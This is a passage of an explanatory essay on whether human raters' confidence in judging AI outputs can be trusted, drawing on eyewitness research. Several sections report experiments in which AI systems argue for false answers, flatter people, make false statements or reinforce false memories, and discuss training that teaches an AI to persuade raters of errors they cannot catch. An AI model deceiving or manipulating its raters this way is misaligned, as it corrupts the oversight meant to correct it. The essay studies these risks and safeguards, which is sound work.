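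The third experiment suggests that arguments give people real evidence as well as persuading them. Some of its 420 students had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a one-line claim about which answer was correct, with no reasons. When students did not learn the right answers afterwards, conversations in the early rounds persuaded them of true answers 81 percent of the time and false ones 48 percent of the time. The bare statements persuaded far fewer students, and worked no better for true answers (25 percent) than for false ones (32 percent). Unlike an argument, a bare statement gives students no reasoning to check for mistakes. These rounds came before the main test, and each student got only true or only false advice, so the comparison is less clean than the one in the fourth experiment.

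On the final question of the third experiment, all the students first answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent. The AI always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded 42 percent of the students who talked to it, compared with 17 percent of those who saw the bare statement. Across both groups, average confidence afterwards was still 81 percent, but only 71 percent of the answers were right.

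The experiments measured average confidence and how often people changed their minds. They do not show how accurate people were at each level of confidence after the conversation, which a confidence-accuracy characteristic requires. Researchers have also recorded judges' confidence in experiments where a judge hears AI systems argue for both answers (debate) or only one (consultancy).

### Does experience with the AI help?

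A rater who works with one system for weeks might learn how far to trust it, but people in the experiments learned this only when someone told them the right answers.

In the first experiment, where students saw the correct answer after each conversation, the AI persuaded 95 percent of those it had previously helped and 61 percent of those it had always misled. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 students who did not see the answers, and the AI persuaded 90 percent of those it had helped and 89 percent of those it had misled. The third experiment randomly assigned students to see the answers or not, and the same pattern appeared on questions the students were sure about. Among students who saw the answers, the AI persuaded 67 percent of those it had helped and 21 percent of those it had misled. Among students who did not, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference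 that could easily be due to chance.

In the second experiment, students rated how often their advisor had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.0 for the misleading version and 3.0 for the helpful one, but students followed both equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to reject one false claim without feeling sure enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

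Raters will often be in the same position as the students who got no feedback, because a developer who already knew the right answers would have less need for raters. Feedback has a drawback too. In the first experiment, students who had seen the AI get four answers right accepted its false answers 96 percent of the time, though their trust was reasonable given the evidence they had.

Flattery was the only tactic in the AI's opening message that predicted success. The odds of persuading someone were about 2.5 times higher when the AI used it, but the AI wasn't randomly assigned to flatter people, and it may have flattered those who already seemed willing to agree. The flattery may therefore not have had the same kind of effect as the detective telling Jennifer Thompson that she had done great. Students who described themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade on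 it. Those who enjoy thinking hard about problems were slightly harder to persuade.

### What does an explanation add to an answer?

Most AI systems that raters judge have not been told to deceive anyone. They give an answer and then explain it, and they may do so without having been asked for a one-sided case. To measure the effect of the explanation, a researcher has to show people the answer first and the explanation afterwards.

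*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) did this in three stages.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After reading its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy by 13 points without changing confidence. The explanation raised only confidence. This fits the definition of contamination quite well, although the rise was small, and an average can't show whether it occurred among people who were right or people who were wrong. If it occurred mostly among those who were right, confidence would have become a better guide to accuracy.

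A second study is closer to raters' work because its participants were labelling data. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles, first alone and then with an AI's prediction and explanation. Their agreement with the reference labels rose only from 47 percent to about 50 percent. Their confidence rose in every condition, regardless of the type of explanation or whether the AI agreed with the reference labels.

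The style of advice affects people's confidence less than it affects their accuracy. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, had 98 people judge 40 factual claims as true or false. After giving a first answer, participants could ask for advice in one of eight rhetorical patterns, which included stating the relevant evidence directly, explaining it step by step, asking probing questions, and deliberately misleading. Average accuracy rose from 56 to 72 percent, and the direct and step-by-step patterns helped most. Probing questions did not improve accuracy, but confidence rose with all eight patterns.

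The probing questions are the most interesting case because people became surer without becoming more accurate. But each pattern had only five claims, so the results for any single pattern are shaky. Two of the researchers, not an AI, wrote the advice, starting each time from the evidence that settled the claim. So even the patterns meant to confuse people often included some of the truth, which may be why they improved accuracy a little. An AI arguing for a false answer has no such evidence to draw on. When Jones and colleagues had GPT-5 defend a wrong answer, it made false statements in 96 percent of the conversations.

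In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and some also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Accuracy hardly changed, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that the more persuasive explanations would reduce it. People who read explanations followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Unplanned analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling the AI's correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

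These people learned after every decision whether they had been right, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, such feedback was what let people adjust. The AI was also explaining its own prediction instead of arguing for an assigned answer. A rater who gets no feedback, or who reads an argument for an assigned answer, may cope less well.

Developers may still want raters to read explanations, because advice often makes people more accurate on average, by 16 points in the study by Sabouri and colleagues. A developer who only needs the best possible labels may accept some inflated confidence. Inflated confidence is a bigger problem for a developer who uses confidence to decide which labels to check, because the remaining errors may now come with high confidence ratings.

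### When people resist the AI, and when it helps them

People don't always go along with a confident AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people short written accounts of events such as operations and car accidents. Some accounts were partly invented. Each came with a judgement from a fictitious lie detector, shown as a position on a slider from certain lie to certain truth. Participants then set their own slider. The detector was right 89 percent of the time for some participants and 54 percent of the time for the others.

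People moved the slider back towards the truth by about 19 points out of 100 when the detector classified someone as lying, but only 5 points the other way when it classified someone as truthful. They moved the slider further when the accusation was more confident.

Some of this is unavoidable, because a person who ignored the detector and left the slider near the middle would be furthest from its most confident judgements. But that would apply equally to confident judgements of truthfulness, and for those the correction did not grow with the detector's confidence. Loconte and colleagues think people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to call someone a liar.

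Their resistance made them worse at the task. Given a random pair of one true account and one false one, the accurate detector would rate the true one as more truthful 90 percent of the time. People who had seen its judgements did so 76 percent of the time. With the inaccurate detector, people did no better than the detector alone.

The experiment limits how far we can generalise from the students who gave in to GPT-4.5, because raters may well resist an AI when agreeing would mean accusing somebody. However, the lie detector gave only a number, which is easier to dismiss than a conversation, as the bare statements in the third experiment showed. Nobody appears to have tested whether people would still defend the accused after the AI spent a minute explaining why the story was false.

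Other research, by the psychologist Chad Dodson and his colleagues, found that AI assistance helped people distinguish correct lineup identifications by eyewitnesses from mistaken ones, as detectives and jurors must (Kelso, Dobolyi and colleagues, 2025, *AI assistance improves people's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect eyewitness lineup identifications*). In an experiment from Kelso's doctoral research, *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?*, the assistance removed a known bias in these evaluations. An earlier paper, *Does Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistance Mitigate Biased Evaluations of Eyewitness Identifications?* (Kelso, Grabman and colleagues, 2024), describes cases where the assistance can help people and cases where it cannot.

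The AI in that work was meant to judge the witness correctly, so it is a poor model for a suggestive argument, but the work does show that advice can add evidence as well as confidence. *Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing* describes a program that sorted the statements of 4,541 adult witnesses into high, medium and low confidence with 71 percent accuracy. A similar program could be useful for estimating the confidence of raters who explain their decisions in words, though at the same accuracy it would misclassify about three in ten explanations.

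### When an AI questions the witness

In one experiment, an AI directly contaminated witnesses' memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a false detail. One question was about a security camera near where the robbers had supposedly dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot.

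One group answered the questions on a written form, another answered them in a chat with a scripted chatbot, and a third answered them in a chat with a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer. The researchers had told the language-model chatbot to agree with people and encourage them. When someone accepted the false detail about the car, it told them they were correct, described what the camera might have recorded and praised their attention. A fourth group went straight to the memory test.

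| Group | False details people later remembered | Confidence in false memories |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 0.48 |
| Written form | 21.6% | 0.84 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 0.81 |
| Chatbot that agreed and praised | 36.4% | 1.02 |

Confidence in *true* memories was about the same in all four groups, between 2.1 and 2.3 on the same scale. Only confidence in false memories rose, so the gap between the two narrowed, much as it does when an officer praises witnesses for their choice. A week later, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot still had as many false memories as before, and held them more confidently than people who had answered no questions.

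The chatbot's replies seem to have created more false memories without making people much surer of each one. Its effect on confidence was not significantly larger than the written form's, so the misleading questions probably caused most of the effect. A leading question on a developer's rating form might therefore contaminate raters even without a persuasive chatbot, although nobody has tested this on people judging AI outputs.

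Raters may also be unable to report afterwards what they would have thought without the AI. In an experiment in *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later they tried to remember which ideas and sentences had been their own. They did worst when they and the chatbot had shared the work. When the idea came from the chatbot and the person wrote the sentence, the odds of correctly identifying where the idea came from were 95 percent lower than when the person had done both. People also overestimated how well they had done on this test.

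These people were recalling who had produced an idea, not how sure they had been of a judgement. But a rater who reads an AI's argument and then writes her reasons for accepting the answer similarly mixes the AI's ideas with her own. If a developer asks her a week later whether the argument changed her mind, she may sincerely say that the reasons were hers all along.

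## Which parts of the eyewitness model fit AI raters, and which do not?

To apply the eyewitness findings to raters, we first have to match the parts of a rating task to the parts of a lineup.

| In a lineup | In a rating task | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect | The AI's answer under review | Well: neither the police nor the developer knows the truth |
| A target-present lineup | An item where that answer is right | Well |
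| A target-absent lineup | An item where that answer is wrong | Well |
| Identifying the suspect | Accepting the answer | Well |
| A filler | A decoy answer that the developer knows is wrong | Most rating tasks have none |
| A leading question or praise | A suggestive argument | Partly: an argument may contain evidence |
| The witness's memory | What the rater knows and can check | Partly: the rater can look again |
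| Initial confidence | Confidence before reading any argument | Only if the rater can tell right from wrong at all |

A rater who accepts or rejects a single answer is like a witness at a showup. There are no fillers, so every mistaken acceptance is of the answer under review. Developers could mix in decoys, and accepting one would show that the rater was guessing, as filler choices did in Houston. The common task of choosing the better of two responses fits the model even less well, because both responses are suspects. If both are wrong and the form has no "neither" option, either choice is an error that the developer can't detect.

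### When is an argument evidence?

A rater who becomes more confident after reading an argument for an AI's answer may have good reason to, because the argument can contain evidence about the answer, whereas a detective's praise adds no evidence about the face a witness saw.

One way to separate evidence from contamination is to test whether the arguments move people towards true answers more than towards false ones. A developer would need a set of answers whose truth is already known. One group of raters would judge them unaided and another group would judge them after reading an argument for each. The measure is the change in discriminability:

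$$\Delta d' = [z(H_1) - z(F_1)] - [z(H_0) - z(F_0)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of true answers that raters accept and $F$ is the share of false ones. A 1 marks the group that read arguments, and a 0 marks the group that didn't. Suppose unaided raters accept 60 percent of true answers and 40 percent of false ones, a d′ of about 0.5. If the arguments raise those figures to 85 and 70 percent, d′ is still about 0.5, and raters accept more true answers only because they accept more answers of both kinds. If the figures rise to 85 and 50 percent, d′ doubles to about 1.0, and the arguments have given raters evidence that helps them tell true answers from false ones.

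By this standard, the arguments in the early rounds of Jones and colleagues' third experiment contained evidence. But in their first experiment, the unsure students were no more likely to accept true answers than false ones.

Even arguments that pass this test can make confidence less trustworthy. Suppose a rater with a d′ of 2 says "certain" only when an answer's apparent strength is 2.47 or more, and is then right 98 percent of the time. If an argument adds 1 unit to the apparent strength of true answers and 0.8 to that of false ones, her d′ rises to 2.2, so she gets better at telling them apart. But unless she also raises her standard for certainty, only 94 percent of her certain judgements will now be right.

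The result also depends on what the rater knows, because people resist a false argument better when they know something that contradicts it. The same explanation of a drug interaction could give a pharmacist evidence but contaminate the judgment of a rater who knows no pharmacology.

### Looking again and learning from mistakes

A rater can usually go back to the AI's answer, whereas a witness can't go back to the crime. *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, by Wixted, Mickes and Fisher, compares memory with DNA. In one respect the AI's answer is more like DNA than memory is, because it will be the same tomorrow and can be checked again, as a DNA sample can if the laboratory has kept part of it.

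But once the rater has read the AI's argument, she may reread the answer with its reasons in mind and, as the experiment on ideas written with a chatbot suggests, mistake them for her own. Rereading also helps only with things she can check. If she doesn't know pharmacology, rereading a claim about a drug interaction won't help her judge whether it is true.

Being able to look at an answer again is still an advantage, though more for the developer than for the rater. The developer can show the same answer to a second rater who has never seen the argument, which police cannot do with a past robbery.

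Raters also make thousands of judgements, while most witnesses see one lineup and may never learn whether they were right. With feedback, a rater could learn how far to trust their own judgement and the AI. *Often Wrong but Never in Doubt* (DeSoto, 2011) offers some evidence that feedback can help. People studied lists of words from categories such as birds, and later were often highly confident that they had seen common members of the category that were not on the list. When DeSoto told people how they had done on a test and let them study the lists again, most of these confident errors disappeared. Leaving unrelated words out of the test helped less. It reduced errors overall, but people still made more of them with the most common words.

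However, DeSoto's participants relearned the same lists, while a rater faces new items every day, often without feedback. Jones and colleagues cite studies in which people adjusted to a human advisor's quality without feedback, for instance when the advisor's guesses were much worse than their own. A rater can notice such a gap only on subjects she already knows well enough to be the better judge.

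### When the AI learns what raters accept

Most officers who give away the suspect do it by accident. An AI system can be much better at persuasion. Jones and colleagues mention experiments in which language models changed political opinions as effectively as expert political consultants. A developer may also unintentionally train a system to persuade, because a reward model built from raters' labels rewards whatever raters accept, including errors they miss.

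The eyewitness model can partly account for deliberate persuasion of raters. In the model, the effect of an influence depends on its strength and on whether it favours true answers, not on whether anyone intended it. If an accidental gesture can make witnesses overconfident, deliberate persuasion should be able to make raters at least as overconfident.

But training also has an effect that no police officer could have, because it changes which wrong answers raters see. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and raters catch 240 of the wrong ones. If training corrects exactly those 240, the AI's accuracy rises from 70 to 94 percent. Raters accept all 60 remaining errors, so the share of errors they catch falls from 80 percent to zero. Real training is less tidy, but it pushes in the same direction. The remaining errors resemble a suspect whom the police found through a sketch,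 because both were selected for looking right.

### What if the first impression is wrong?

The most serious difference concerns the witness's memory. In Gronlund and Benjamin's signal detection account, an innocent suspect matches a witness's memory less well, on average, than a guilty one. If both matched equally well, there would be no reason to expect confidence to indicate accuracy.

Wixted and colleagues compare eyewitness evidence to DNA evidence. A test on a degraded sample may show only that one person in four would match it, but the result is still useful because it comes with a valid indication of how weak it is. In their view, a witness's initial confidence also indicates how strong or weak the evidence is. But a rater who judges something beyond her knowledge may have no valid signal and not realise it, or her first impression may favour the wrong answer.

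The psychologist Asher Koriat has studied this last problem since the 1970s. In 1975 he had people match pairs of opposites in unfamiliar languages with English pairs such as "beautiful" and "ugly". They were right 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy rose from 54 percent when they thought they were guessing wildly to 66 percent when they were most confident. The next year he added many pairs that most people get wrong. On those, people were more confident in the popular wrong answer than in the right one.

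Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, found the same thing with general knowledge. Forty-one students answered 105 two-choice questions, including some he had chosen because they mislead people, and rated their confidence from 50 to 100 percent. He then sorted the questions by whether at least 28 students had agreed on an answer.

| Questions | Average confidence | Right answers | Correlation between confidence and accuracy (gamma) |
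|---|---|---|---|
| 35 where most chose the right answer | 78% | 81% | +.47 |
| 57 with no clear majority | 65% | 53% | +.04 |
| 13 where most chose the wrong answer | 69% | 23% | −.24 |

Gamma compares each of a student's right answers with each of their wrong ones. If ties are left out, a gamma of +.47 means the student was more confident in the right answer in about 74 percent of these pairs, and −.24 means about 38 percent. So on the misleading questions, a developer would have done better to trust the less confident answers.

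The pattern was the same in the more and less knowledgeable halves of the students. Students also chose the popular answer faster, so on misleading questions the wrong answers came more quickly. Speed helps to identify accurate witnesses, but here it would have misled a developer too. But the reversal was weaker than the usual relationship between confidence and accuracy. Koriat compared 13 questions whose popular answer was right with 13 whose popular answer was wrong, with similar majorities in both sets. Students were more confident in the popular answer than in the unpopular one by 16 points when the popular answer was right and by only 5 points when it was wrong.

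### Why confidence follows the popular answer

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes that people answer a question by drawing a few considerations from a pool that most people share. They choose the answer that most of these considerations support, and they are more confident when the considerations support it more consistently.

In a simplified version, a person thinks of $n$ considerations, $k$ of which support the answer she chooses. If $p$ is the share of considerations in the pool that favour the right answer, then

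$$\text{odds that she is right} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2k-n}$$

The table shows the results for five considerations. In the first column of percentages, 70 percent of the pool favours the right answer, and in the second, 70 percent favours the wrong one. The last column mixes nine questions of the first kind with one of the second.

| Considerations that agree | Helpful question | Misleading question | One in ten misleading |
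|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 70% right | 30% right | 66% right |
| 4 of 5 | 93% right | 7% right | 84% right |
| 5 of 5 | 99% right | 1% right | 89% right |

The figures for helpful questions resemble a CAC from a good lineup. People answer misleading questions in the same way and with the same confidence, but their most confident answers to these are nearly all wrong. If one question in ten is misleading, the accuracy of the most confident answers falls from 99 to 89 percent.

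*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) brings together 16 experiments that showed this reversal on tasks such as comparing line lengths, remembering sentences and predicting other people's preferences. Koriat also tested 120 students on 124 items, half of which usually mislead people. They got 69 percent of the ordinary items right and 31 percent of the misleading ones, but their average confidence was 70 percent for both.

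Koriat argues that confidence usually tracks accuracy because people have adapted to a world in which the common answer tends to be right. He leaves eyewitnesses out of his conclusions because it is hard to say what a representative sample of crimes would look like. A representative sample of AI outputs may be even harder to define. A system that learned from human writing probably repeats some common misconceptions, and training on raters' labels would leave those in place.

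Jones and colleagues also seem to have used a mixture of questions that most people get right and questions that most people get wrong. When 90 students tried them out, 88 percent got a question about a lottery right, but only 19 percent got one about a canoe right. Koriat's account predicts that confidence would be a good guide to accuracy on the lottery question but a bad one on the canoe question. This may be why people's confident answers to the whole set were barely more accurate than their other answers.

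Confidence may be no better a guide to accuracy when people judge arguments than when they recall facts. *Confidence judgments in syllogistic reasoning* reports an experiment in which people evaluated 24 syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Here too, people were more confident when they gave the popular answer. Their more confident answers were therefore more likely to be right on syllogisms that most people got right, and more likely to be wrong on those that most people got wrong. A rater who checks whether an AI's reasoning holds together does a similar task.

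Asking a second rater does not solve this problem either. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, put people into virtual pairs and took the more confident member's answer. This beat the better member of the pair on questions that most people get right, but did worse on questions that most people get wrong. The same would presumably happen to a developer who settled disagreements by trusting the more confident rater.

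### Words that were never on the list

Kurt DeSoto and Henry Roediger found a similar reversal in recognition memory, which is closer to a lineup. They left the five most commonly named members of each category off the lists that people studied (Roediger and DeSoto, 2014, *Confidence and memory*). Masset and Kepecs, who reanalysed the data in *Resolving the reversal paradox of memory confidence*, report that people heard 150 words from 10 lists. They then heard 300 words, judged whether each was old or new, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Half of the 300 were old. The new ones were 50 words closely related to the lists, 50 weakly related and 50 unrelated. DeSoto and Roediger ran the experiment twice, with 48 people each time.

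For words people had studied, higher confidence went with higher accuracy. For closely related new words, people were more confident when they wrongly called a word old than when they correctly called it new. A companion paper on the same kind of lists, *Positive and Negative Correlations Between Confidence and Accuracy for the Same Events*, reports zero or negative correlations for unstudied words from the studied categories, and advises caution about confidence when people must choose between very similar events.

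This doesn't match Koriat's finding perfectly. People correctly rejected 56 to 57 percent of the closely related words, so the popular answer was right on average, but confidence was still higher for the wrong one. One possible reason is that every mistake about a new word is a "yes", and people may feel surer when they recognise something than when they don't. The reanalysis does support Koriat at the level of single words. The more people mistook a new word for one they had heard, the more confident they were in the mistake (the correlation between a word's accuracy and confidence in the mistake was −.36). For studied words, the same correlation was +.37.

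Masset and Kepecs argue that the paradox comes from sorting words by whether they really were old, which the person taking the test can't see. Among all the words that people *called* old, higher confidence still meant higher accuracy. A developer also can't see which answers are true and knows only which ones raters accepted, so a CAC of accepted answers could rise with confidence even when confidence is misleading for the wrong answers alone.

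How high it rises depends on how many wrong answers resemble right ones. *Applying confidence accuracy characteristic plots to old/new recognition memory experiments* (Tekin, DeSoto and colleagues, 2021) plots CACs for three published data sets of this kind. Confident "old" judgements were generally quite accurate, but the relationship between confidence and accuracy changed when the new words were related to the studied ones. John Wixted, the leading defender of eyewitness confidence, co-wrote both this paper and *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory*, which accepts that confidence and accuracy can be negatively correlated in certain circumstances.

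For AI outputs, the equivalent of a closely related word is an almost correct answer, such as the right drug at ten times the proper dose or a long proof with one bad step.

### Which rating tasks does the model suit?

The eyewitness model should apply best when a rater can tell right answers from wrong ones without help, including the wrong answers this particular AI gives. Examples are checking a summary against a short document or a quotation against its source. Judging whether a photograph is real may also qualify, since the unaided raters in that study were more accurate when they were more confident. On tasks like these, a rater's initial confidence is evidence of accuracy that a suggestive argument could destroy, so it is worth recording before the rater reads one.

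The eyewitness model should not apply when raters lack the knowledge to answer the question. If someone with no medical training judges a treatment plan, her initial confidence may not predict her accuracy at all, and then shielding it from influence has no benefit. An argument with evidence she can check may be her only way to reach the right answer, so hiding it from her would do harm. The model also does not fit questions with no right answer, such as which of two poems is better, because there is no accuracy for confidence to predict.

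Many tasks will fall in between, with mostly ordinary items and a few misleading ones. These tasks may be the most dangerous, because a developer would see that confident raters are right 89 percent of the time and conclude that the eyewitness model applies, but could not use the raters' confidence to identify the misleading items.

A task can also move from one group to another. When a developer keeps training an AI on the same raters' judgements, the mistakes those raters can recognise should become rarer while the ones they can't recognise remain, so a confidence curve measured before that training may no longer hold after it.

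## Can the safeguards used for eyewitnesses protect raters' confidence?

When raters can tell right answers from wrong ones on their own, their first impressions are worth protecting. All five rules for a pristine lineup have counterparts for raters, as does the later advice to test a witness's memory only once.

| Lineup rule | Rater version |
|---|---|
| Ask for confidence as soon as the witness chooses | Record the rater's answer and confidence before she reads any argument, and keep them |
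| The officer does not know who the suspect is | Hide which answer the AI or the employer favours |
| Warn that the culprit may not be there | Warn that every answer on offer may be wrong, and let the rater say so |
| One suspect among fillers, and he does not stand out | Mix in plausible answers that the developer knows are wrong |
| Test a witness's memory only once | Do not count a second rating of the same item as independent |

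Most experiments on these safeguards studied people who took an AI's advice rather than people who rated its outputs, and usually measured accuracy more thoroughly than confidence.

### Judging before reading the AI's argument

The clearest support for this rule comes from a study of trainee teachers at a Chinese university. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave them short classroom scenarios and asked them to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered, rated their confidence, read an AI's recommendation and then answered again. Another group read the recommendation before answering. Half of the 12 recommendations matched the answer that a panel of experts had agreed on. The other half contained a deliberate mistake in equally professional language, such as concluding that a pupil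 who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work was not engaged.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with good advice | 65% | 66% |
| Accuracy with misleading advice | 54% | 37% |
| Average confidence with misleading advice | about 70% | about 70% |

The last row follows from the study's figures for accuracy and overconfidence. When the advice was misleading, students who judged before seeing it did about as well as a third group that had no AI. When the advice was good, the order made no clear difference, though 148 students are too few to rule out a modest loss.

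Judging first made wrong answers rarer but barely changed students' confidence in them. When students were wrong after misleading advice, their average confidence was 63 percent if they had judged first and 65 percent if they had seen the AI first. A developer who looked only at average final confidence could not have told that the students who saw the AI first were 16 points less accurate.

By contrast, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) found no overall benefit from judging before seeing the AI's answer. In the study, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them that the AI was 96 percent accurate, then lowered its accuracy in steps from 90 percent to zero. In the last stage, when the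 AI was always wrong, participants who judged first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw its answer first. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable.

The study is small, and in the last stage the researchers also paired the sounds with the wrong pictures, so the reversal may not generalise. The fall in confidence is more worrying for anyone who relies on first ratings. Among those who judged first, unaided accuracy held steady throughout, but the confidence they stated *before* seeing the AI's answer fell. The AI kept contradicting them, which seems to have made them doubt themselves. Unlike a witness's initial confidence, which comes before any outside information, a rater's first rating of her thirtieth item comes after 29 encounters with the AI. Developers who want an uncontaminated measure should collect some ratings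 before the rater sees any of the AI's advice.

The rule protects only the first rating. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already made their own assessment moved about halfway towards the AI's figure on average, and further under time pressure. Order still matters when there is no right answer. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries influenced people's attitudes and purchase intentions more when people read them before other users' reviews than after. The influence of the users' reviews did not depend on the order.

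Having raters judge before they see the AI's answer requires a second pass through every item. Showing the AI's answer only when it contradicts the rater could save time. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 people who had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5 percent of the time. People who judged first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed were right 93.2 percent of the time, which was better than working alone but not significantly better than always seeing the AI's answer.

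When the AI was wrong, however, they did worse than people who always saw its answer. In 26 percent of those cases the person had made the same mistake, so the system showed nothing and the error went uncorrected. People who rightly switched to the AI's answer were no more confident than those who ended up wrong, so a developer who weighted labels by final confidence would undervalue the corrections.

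In an earlier experiment, Kokje and colleagues let participants ask for advice when they wanted it. Participants asked on 27 percent of the pairs and were about as accurate overall as when the advice was always shown. They avoided some bad advice but also missed some good advice.

The rule is practical in working projects. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what sentences reveal about their speakers, in batches of more than 10,000, and saw a language model's labels only after making their own. The model's labels included clues the annotators had missed. For example, an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker. An expert reviewed only the disagreements, so mistakes that the model and the annotators shared would have gone unnoticed here too.

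### Hiding the answer the AI favours

An officer running a lineup cannot reveal the suspect to the witness if the officer doesn't know who the suspect is. The closest equivalent for raters is to show them the evidence an AI has found without its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with people doing real rating work. They judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The main results cover 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence was low.

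Raters who saw only search results and quotations were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for unaided raters. They did better than unaided raters when the assistant's hidden verdict was right (79 percent against 71) and no worse when it was wrong (64 against 62). Raters who saw the verdict and the reasoning were right up to 86 percent of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The verdict did no significant harm on its own but did harm when it came with reasons or a confidence score, as we would expect if suggestive arguments are the problem.

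Some raters saw two full arguments, one for each verdict. This removed the harm but also the help, perhaps because raters ignored both arguments.

Showing the quotations alone no longer helped once the pool of raters had more practice and its unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75 to 83 percent. By then, the full output, including the verdict and its confidence score, made raters less accurate than they were unaided. The study reports raters' accuracy but not their confidence, so it supports hiding the verdict to get better labels but does not show whether hiding it protects their confidence.

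Quotations can also favour one answer, because somebody has to choose them. If the assistant quotes only what supports its verdict, the rater may be able to guess the verdict.

Hiding the AI's verdict deprives raters of help that can be valuable when the AI is usually right. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court cases relied on some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from good advice than they lost from bad. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one kind of AI help raised accuracy by 17 points on difficult items where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. The case for hiding the verdict is stronger when the rater's job is to check the AI, since a rater who follows its verdict is no longer checking it.

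The employer's preferences are easier to hide. When raters compare two models, the form can shuffle the responses and leave out the models' names. The reason to do this comes from the lineup experiments in which witnesses picked up an administrator's expectations without noticing.

### Warnings and permission to reject every answer

Jain and colleagues warned raters in several places that the assistant's summary and evidence could be misleading and that its verdict could be wrong. The warnings did not stop raters from relying on the assistant too much when it gave reasons. Every assisted group saw the warnings, so we can't tell whether raters would have relied on it even more without them.

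Warning raters that all the answers may be wrong is little use if the form doesn't let them report that. But even with that option, people may not use it once they have seen an AI's answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The AI almost always got these details wrong, and people could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people declined 36 percent of the time without AI and 6 percent of the time when they could consult it. In the second, the figures were 44 and 3 percent.

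In a later experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 and cut correct answers from 28 to 10 percent. Paying people 10 cents for a right answer and charging them 10 cents for a wrong one did not restore the "don't know" answers. When the researchers repeated the stakes before every question, people with AI access declined to answer 8 percent of the time instead of 2, but people without it declined 41 percent of the time. Because the AI was nearly always wrong by design, the fall in accuracy doesn't show how AI affects accuracy in ordinary use. The results do suggest that a "none of these" or "can't tell" option should come before the AI's answer.

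Asking for confidence may also discourage people from answering "I don't know". In the experiment that asked for a confidence rating after every answer, 17 percent of answers without AI were "I don't know", far fewer than in the first two experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that the request may have encouraged guessing. The comparison is between separate experiments, so the evidence is weak, but a form could let raters decline to answer before it asks for their confidence.

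This rule leaves some items without a label, and somebody else has to judge them, so developers may be tempted to discourage the option. Jain and colleagues offered "Can't confidently assess", but asked raters to try to avoid it and scored it as wrong. That suits a study of accuracy, but it teaches raters to guess.

### Planting wrong answers

Fillers in a lineup draw some guesses away from the suspect and reveal how much witnesses are guessing. Planted errors can reveal how much raters are guessing. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts on teaching checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught only 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. This gives a d′ of about 1.1, which means they could tell good assessments from bad ones to some extent.

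Without planted errors, the developer would have seen only that the experts accepted most of the AI's output, which could have meant that the AI was good. The experts seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, whether the AI's rating was right (17 percent of ratings) or contained a planted error (21 percent). So the AI probably did those ratings little harm, but its correct assessments can't have helped much.

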